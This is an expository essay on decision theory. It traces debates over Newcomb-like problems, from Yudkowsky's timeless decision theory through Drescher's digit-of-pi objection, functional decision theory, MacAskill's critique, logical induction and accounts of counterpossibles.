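| With the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Without the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose that half the population has the gene, and that 80% of carriers chew gum but only 20% of other people do. Then 80% of chewers are carriers, and the overall death rate among chewers is 0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 8%, or 72.8%. Among people who don't chew, the rate is 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 11%, or 28.6%. An evidential theorist who relies on these figures avoids gum.

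A causal theorist assigns a 50% chance to having the gene whether or not she chews gum. She calculates her risk as 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she doesn't, so she chews, and most people agree with her choice. She would chew at any gene frequency, because gum lowers the risk for people with and without the gene.

Yudkowsky first notes that even a causal theorist would see a difference between the gum problem and Newcomb's problem. She would bind herself to one-box before the Predictor examines her, since that would cause the Predictor to fill the box, but she would not bind herself to avoid gum, since that could not rid her of the gene.

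In his fuller explanation, he first asks how the correlation could arise among people who have read the research. If they were all causal decision theorists, they would all chew, and chewing would not be evidence about anyone's genes. So he imagines a population in which people without the gene follow a naive version of EDT and avoid gum, while the gene causes its carriers to follow a different decision procedure and chew. His diagram has a logical node for each procedure's output. The gene determines which procedure a person's brain runs, but no arrow leads from either output to the gene.

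Louie carries the gene. If he thinks "had I avoided gum, I probably wouldn't have the gene", he imagines his own output changing while every other carrier's stays the same. Yudkowsky objects that this repeats Bob's mistake of giving one computation two outputs. If the carriers' procedure told them to avoid gum, they would all avoid it. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of good health, and 99% of them would die instead of 89%. A timeless agent therefore chews gum. Unlike the gene, the contents of box B depend on the output of the agent's computation.

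### The tickle defence

Evidential theorists can use Eells's tickle defence to recommend chewing the gum. The agent can already infer from her urge to chew that she probably has the gene, so she need only consider the protective effect of chewing. For agents who can't identify their own motives, Eells proposed treating a tentative decision as evidence, reconsidering, and repeating this until the decision settles. Yudkowsky objects that it may never settle.

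Yudkowsky's larger complaint is that Eells also used the tickle defence to justify two-boxing. Yudkowsky wants a theory under which an agent chews gum and takes only box B, and he says that evidential theorists can't use the defence in one case and ignore it in the other without giving a reason.

The calculators seem to supply a difference between the chewing gum problem and Newcomb's problem. Noticing an urge can settle whether you have a gene, because the gene is a physical fact about you. But Andy can know everything about his state at 7 a.m. without knowing what his computation will output, and that output connects his choice to the box. An evidential theorist who adds the logical node to her beliefs can therefore chew gum and still one-box. She would agree with TDT in both problems, so the calculators seem to help EDT more than they count against it.

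Her position is weaker when she can't detect the influence on her. Neal describes a lesion that causes cancer and also affects which decision rule people use, so that those who have it tend to conclude that they should smoke. They feel no urge beforehand that would reveal the lesion, so the decision itself is the evidence of it. EDT then seems to recommend not smoking, even though smoking is harmless in the story. Eells held that no such cause could affect a rational person's decision rule. Neal answers that careful people have long disagreed about Newcomb's problem, so many of them must be using the wrong rule.

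TDT has a gap in the same place. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* assumes the agent knows the initial state of her computation, including her desires, so she has already felt any tickle. Yudkowsky says there that the theory, as he had formulated it, doesn't cover an agent who can't observe her own desires.

### The missing algorithm

The 2010 paper states its central rule informally but never gives the full algorithm. Yudkowsky postpones it, saying he wants to add some steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which requires an act to still look best once you have decided on it. He plans to justify these steps by working through another problem, but the paper ends instead with a discussion of free will and determinism.

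He had warned in the forum post that a complete algorithm would be difficult to produce, because it would have to find the right diagram itself, and at the time computers could learn only small ones, even without logical nodes. In Andy's case, a person draws the diagram and decides where D belongs. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2023) later presented TDT as a decision algorithm that operates on Bayesian networks, the type of probability diagram that Pearl's method is based on.

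## Which facts depend on the choice: the debate from 2010 to 2026

A decision theory that supplies its own diagrams needs a rule for which variables depend on the logical node for a decision, because an agent can infer many facts from her own choice but only some of them depend on it.

### A number that is prime or isn't

Yudkowsky discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem from Martin Gardner's 1974 column. Box B is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a large integer. You win $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but you have no way of testing it. The Predictor wrote down a prime if and only if it expected you to take only box B. Gardner thought it obvious that willpower could not change whether a number is prime.

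Suppose the Predictor had two slips ready, one with 1,000,003, which is prime, and one with 1,000,001, which is 101 × 9,901. The Predictor's forecast determines which slip goes into the box but doesn't change the factors of either number. If it had predicted a different choice, you would have found the other slip.

That would be enough if the box were opaque, but in Gardner's version you can see the number. Suppose you see 1,000,003 and can't tell whether it is prime. If you imagine making each choice in turn, then for at least one of them you must imagine either that the slip has a different number on it or that 1,000,003 has different factors.

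Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can change whether a number is prime, and adds that "nothing we do can possibly change our own decisions", because a decision is also the only possible output of a fixed computation. An egg changes if it is whole at 7 a.m. and broken at 8 a.m., but a particular decision never has one value and later another. He wants decision theorists to talk about determining outcomes, even outcomes that are already fixed, instead of changing them.

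To show that choices can matter even if the future is fixed, he imagines an alien author who writes a novel and has living people act it out. Hidden machinery pushes events back on course whenever someone departs from the plot. In that world, the outcome would be the same whatever anyone decided. As far as we know, our world has no such machinery, and people's decisions help produce the outcome.

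Yudkowsky gives a good answer to Gardner's argument as Gardner stated it. If being fixed were enough to put a fact beyond an agent's control, her own decision would be beyond her control too. But his answer doesn't distinguish the fixed facts that a decision determines from those it doesn't, such as the fact that 17 is prime.

### Drescher's digit of π

*A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (Drescher 2010) gives an example in which the theory seems to get wrong which facts depend on the choice. Gary Drescher had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that computation B depends on computation A if supposing various outputs for A lets us infer something new about the output of B.

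In Drescher's example, both boxes are transparent. In the basic version, from his book *Good and Real*, the Predictor simulates you looking at a full box B and fills the real one if the simulated you leaves the $1,000 behind. Drescher then adds a digit of π. The Predictor picks a huge number i at random and computes whether the ith digit is zero. You learn i but can't compute the digit, so you give zero a probability of 10%. The Predictor now fills box B if either you would one-box on seeing it full or the digit is zero, but not both.

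| Your choice on seeing a full box B | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Box B is empty | Box B is full |
| Two-box | Box B is full | Box B is empty |

You look and see the million. The simulation made the same choice you make, so the digit is zero if you two-box and nonzero if you one-box. Your choice lets you infer the digit, so by Yudkowsky's definition the digit depends on your choice. Under TDT, you should then take both boxes to make the digit zero if you badly want it to be.

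Drescher considered this plainly wrong, since nobody has any choice about the digits of π. He suggested imagining many rounds, with a new player and a new digit each time. The digit is zero for 10% of the one-boxers and 10% of the two-boxers, but 90% of the one-boxers get the million and only 10% of the two-boxers do. A commenter objected that every two-boxer who sees the million also gets a zero, so a player who sees it can choose to be one of them. Drescher answered that if you were to two-box, box B would probably be empty, even though you can see it's full.

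Wei Dai worked through the problem using his own theory, in which an agent chooses the best rule for responding to a full box without taking into account that she has seen one. He supposed that a zero is worth $1 billion to her, and that she takes both boxes if box B is empty:

One-boxing: 0.1 × $1,000,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $100,900,100

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,101,000

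The billion adds $100 million to both totals, so it doesn't affect the choice, and one-boxing wins by $799,100. Drescher admired this but suspected that it assumed what it was meant to prove. Wei Dai had described the game as a short program that uses the same decision function for the agent and the simulation. A causal theorist could write a program that treats the simulation's output as a constant. Both programs would correctly describe everything that actually happens, but two-boxing would be the better choice under the causal theorist's program.

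### Three calculators that make mistakes

In the discussion of Drescher's post, Yudkowsky acknowledged that this part of his theory was unfinished and suggested two ways to complete it. One was to draw a diagram of mathematics, showing which facts make others true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat mathematical facts that we learn by observation differently from those we learn by proof. In Drescher's problem, you learn how your choice and the digit are related only by looking at a box. The box should therefore have its own variable, with arrows into it from the decision and the digit. Setting the decision then changes the box but not the digit.

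Yudkowsky supported the use of such arrows with another calculator example. Three unreliable calculators work on the same problem, and two show 17 while one shows 18, so you conclude that the answer is probably 17. If each is right nine times out of ten, and you thought beforehand that 17 and 18 were equally likely and that a calculator that erred would show the other number, the odds are now 9 to 1 in favor of 17. The unknown answer behaves like a common cause of the three displays, each of which may be wrong. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was the right diagram. He thought a more principled one might represent uncertainty about which calculation each faulty machine had carried out.

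The example gives a good reason to draw arrows from answers to screens, but it helps less with the digit of π. You use the three screens to estimate one answer, and you never have to suppose a false answer. In Drescher's problem, you look at a full box and must suppose a choice that you might not make. Either the digit or the box's contents must then differ from what they actually are. Yudkowsky wanted the contents to differ, but he admitted that the digit is no more constant than the decision, and that "to change any of them makes the model equally inconsistent".

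Drescher also doubted that anyone could separate proof from observation. If an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, you read the result off a screen, but you would surely want to count that result as mathematics. Conversely, a Predictor could calculate from the laws of physics and the universe's initial state that box B is full, and tell you this as a mathematical result. You could then face the same problem with your eyes shut.

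Yudkowsky went on to suggest that once a computation has finished and affected something physical, anything people learn from its effects should go into the diagram as a further effect. He called this rule a bit ad hoc, but it helps with a second problem. Without some such rule, he remarked, a decision could end up "correlated" with unrelated things such as the price of fish. Suppose you are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A trustworthy source says that you and Agent X will make the same choice. Agent X may be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the source may have simulated you and compared the results. In that case, your cooperation would not make the paper cooperate. If someone had instead compared two programs and proved, without running either, that their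 outputs must match, the match would be a reason to cooperate.

A commenter proposed a simpler rule: never infer one mathematical fact from another by way of a physical one. Another commenter described a game in which this rule costs money. You choose a number C, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and a hidden computation outputs E, which can also be 0, 1 or 2. You win 10 to the power of (E + C) mod 3, which is $1, $10 or $100. A screen shows (E − D) mod 3, where D is a perfect prediction of your choice. If the screen shows 0, E must equal your choice, so choosing 0 would win $1, choosing 1 would win $100 and choosing 2 would win $10. A player who reasons this way always wins $100. Under the proposed rule, the player can't use the screen to learn about E, so every choice looks equally good, with an average prize of $37.

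### Subjunctive dependence

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares replaced TDT with functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome. They said that when two physical systems, such as the two calculators, compute the same function, the behavior of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. If one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can expect another to show the same, even one built by aliens on the far side of the universe.

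They contrast this with mere correlation. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Ordinary causation counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe the rule for choosing similarly. When an FDT agent imagines her algorithm giving a different output, she imagines every other instance of the algorithm giving that output too.

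FDT also differs from the other theories in how an agent uses what she sees. When she sees that box B is full, she sets the output that her decision function gives for the input "full box", instead of first becoming certain that the box is full and then comparing her options. If her diagram shows the digit of π as a separate cause of the box's contents, her calculation in Drescher's problem matches Wei Dai's, and she one-boxes.

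William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argued that FDT agents disregard too much. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, left a note explaining that she put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right box. An FDT agent takes the left box, because if its algorithm had that output, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill thinks it absurd to choose a certain and horrible death over paying $100. The defence is that agents who choose this way almost never find a bomb, but this does not help an agent who has found one.

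Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that would take any logical statement and describe how things would be if it were true, but they didn't know how to define one. Their formula therefore needs a ready-made diagram showing what would follow from each output. Pearl had explained how to discover causal structure through observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for subjunctive dependence. They called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

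Asking "What if I used a different decision function?" does not avoid the problem, because the Predictor forecasts the output of the function the agent actually uses. For the forecast to match her choice, she must still suppose that this function behaves differently.

MacAskill concluded that FDT was more a "promissory note" than a decision theory. In one of his examples, Scots tend to one-box, English people tend to two-box, and a predictor looks only at nationality. The predictor isn't running anyone's algorithm, so FDT would seem to recommend two-boxing, but without an account of subjunctive dependence nobody can be sure. He also imagined a physical process that influences both what people choose and what the box contains, and then an observer who looks at the process and fills the box accordingly. As the observer becomes more sophisticated, FDT must at some point switch from two-boxing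 to one-boxing. MacAskill found it implausible that a tiny change in the observer could matter so much.

### A calculator with its minus signs reversed

MacAskill also questioned whether two machines ever really compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator like ours, except that it puts a minus sign in front of positive results and leaves it off negative ones. For 2 + 2, our calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign machine computes the sum and then negates it. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, both machines compute the same function in different notations. MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't settle which description is correct. Whether the Predictor ran your algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, would then depend on how someone chose to read the Predictor's symbols.

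Defenders of FDT replied in online discussions that the foreign calculator must find the real sum before it can reverse the sign, so it computes our calculator's function as an intermediate step. A sceptic answered that we could equally well describe our calculator as finding −4 and dropping the minus sign.

With a logical node, we don't need to settle that argument. One node represents the sum, with an arrow to each screen. Our calculator displays the sum, and the foreign one displays it with the sign reversed. If you see 7336 on ours, you expect −7336 on the other, however people abroad read the minus sign. The same reasoning applies to a simulation that prints "two" when it chooses one box. If the machinery that fills box B responds to "two" by putting in the million, the contents of the real box will still match the real choice.

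MacAskill's broader worry, which is harder to answer, is that we can describe almost any complicated process as carrying out almost any computation if we may interpret physical states however we like. He imagines that something in the US economy happens to correspond to an FDT agent's algorithm, so that she can't suppose a different output without also supposing a different economy. We could exclude most such interpretations by requiring them to help with prediction. A code for reading the agent's choice from the economy doesn't help if you have to know her choice before you can construct it.

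But a choice can help predict a fact that doesn't depend on it. Once you see the million in Drescher's game, your choice perfectly predicts a digit of π, even though the digit doesn't depend on what you choose. So the reply to MacAskill shows how two machines can share a node despite differences in notation, but not which other facts should vary when an agent sets that node.

### Supposing that a computation had another output

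In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which supplied the method for assigning probabilities that Yudkowsky lacked in 2010. Their algorithm gives every statement in a formal language a probability and revises it as proofs come in. It works like a market in which simple programs trade tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true, and the prices serve as probabilities. No trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If there is no quick way to predict a remote digit of π, the probability that it is zero should settle near 10% well before anyone computes it.

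Logical induction doesn't supply a rule for supposing that a computation had another output. It can provide conditional probabilities, but these measure evidence. In Drescher's game, if box B is full and you two-box, the digit is certainly zero, and good conditional probabilities will reflect this. An agent who used them to choose would make the mistake Drescher described.

A counterpossible is a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition. On the traditional view all counterpossibles are true, which would make them useless for choosing. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) gives two examples from the theory of computation, one true and one false. Both suppose that an algorithm could decide, for every formula of logic, whether it is valid, which is impossible. It is true that if one could, an algorithm could also decide whether any given program will eventually stop. It is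 false that an algorithm could then decide every truth of arithmetic. Computer scientists make such comparisons by imagining a device that answers one kind of question and asking what else they could compute with its help.

There is no such standard method for supposing that a particular sum had a different answer. When MacAskill tries to imagine that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he arrives at a world with different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a forum post about a bet on a digit of π, a reader asked what would happen if the bet were about the number 0 instead. If we can suppose that an even digit of π is odd, can we also suppose that 0 is odd? The reader concluded that any answer would be more or less arbitrary.

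Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who criticized FDT in 2018, asked why an agent should have to suppose anything impossible when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes, which is possible. Alexander Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper for the Amsterdam Colloquium of December 2024. If "my decision algorithm" names one particular function, that function couldn't have had a different output. If the phrase means whichever function I happen to use, the output could have been different because I could have used another function. Kocurek argues that FDT still recommends one-boxing on the second reading, and that this reading suits most people because they don't know what function they use.

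This approach handles Drescher's problem well, because π is the same whatever kind of agent you are. It also works for Andy, because if he had been a different kind of agent at 7 a.m., the experimenters would have copied a different mind, and the copy might have chosen differently.

But Andy and his copy have a physical common cause. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, could come from unrelated factories and both be set to 678 × 987. If someone had given the one in Mongolia a different problem, the one on Neptune would still show 669186. Likewise, if you and a stranger independently came to use the same decision function, supposing that you were another kind of agent would not change the stranger's choice. So Schwarz's suggestion avoids impossible suppositions by giving up the kind of connection that Yudkowsky introduced the logical node to represent.

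It also doesn't work for an agent who is certain which function she uses and would stay certain whatever its output. Kocurek mentions a decision theorist wholly committed to one theory, and artificial agents that can read their own source code. The second case matters because MIRI's researchers developed FDT with artificial agents in mind.

For agents like these, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. To suppose that 678 × 987 is 669168, you interpret the symbols in a way that makes the statement true, then see what else is true under that interpretation. The ordinary rules of probability still hold in the theorist's language even when the agent's words change meaning, which answers Schwarz's concern that impossible suppositions might break those rules. But very many interpretations would make the statement true, and Kocurek grants that he has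 no complete theory of which to use. In Drescher's problem, some interpretations would change the digit of π along with the decision, and others would not.

Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn which connections to assume by finding out which ones earn them the most. In Drescher's game, what an agent learned would depend on how the trainer scored it. If it compared its winnings only in the rounds where it saw a full box, it would learn to two-box, because two-boxers who see the million always get their zero as well. It would learn to one-box if it compared its average winnings over all rounds, including those where box B was empty.
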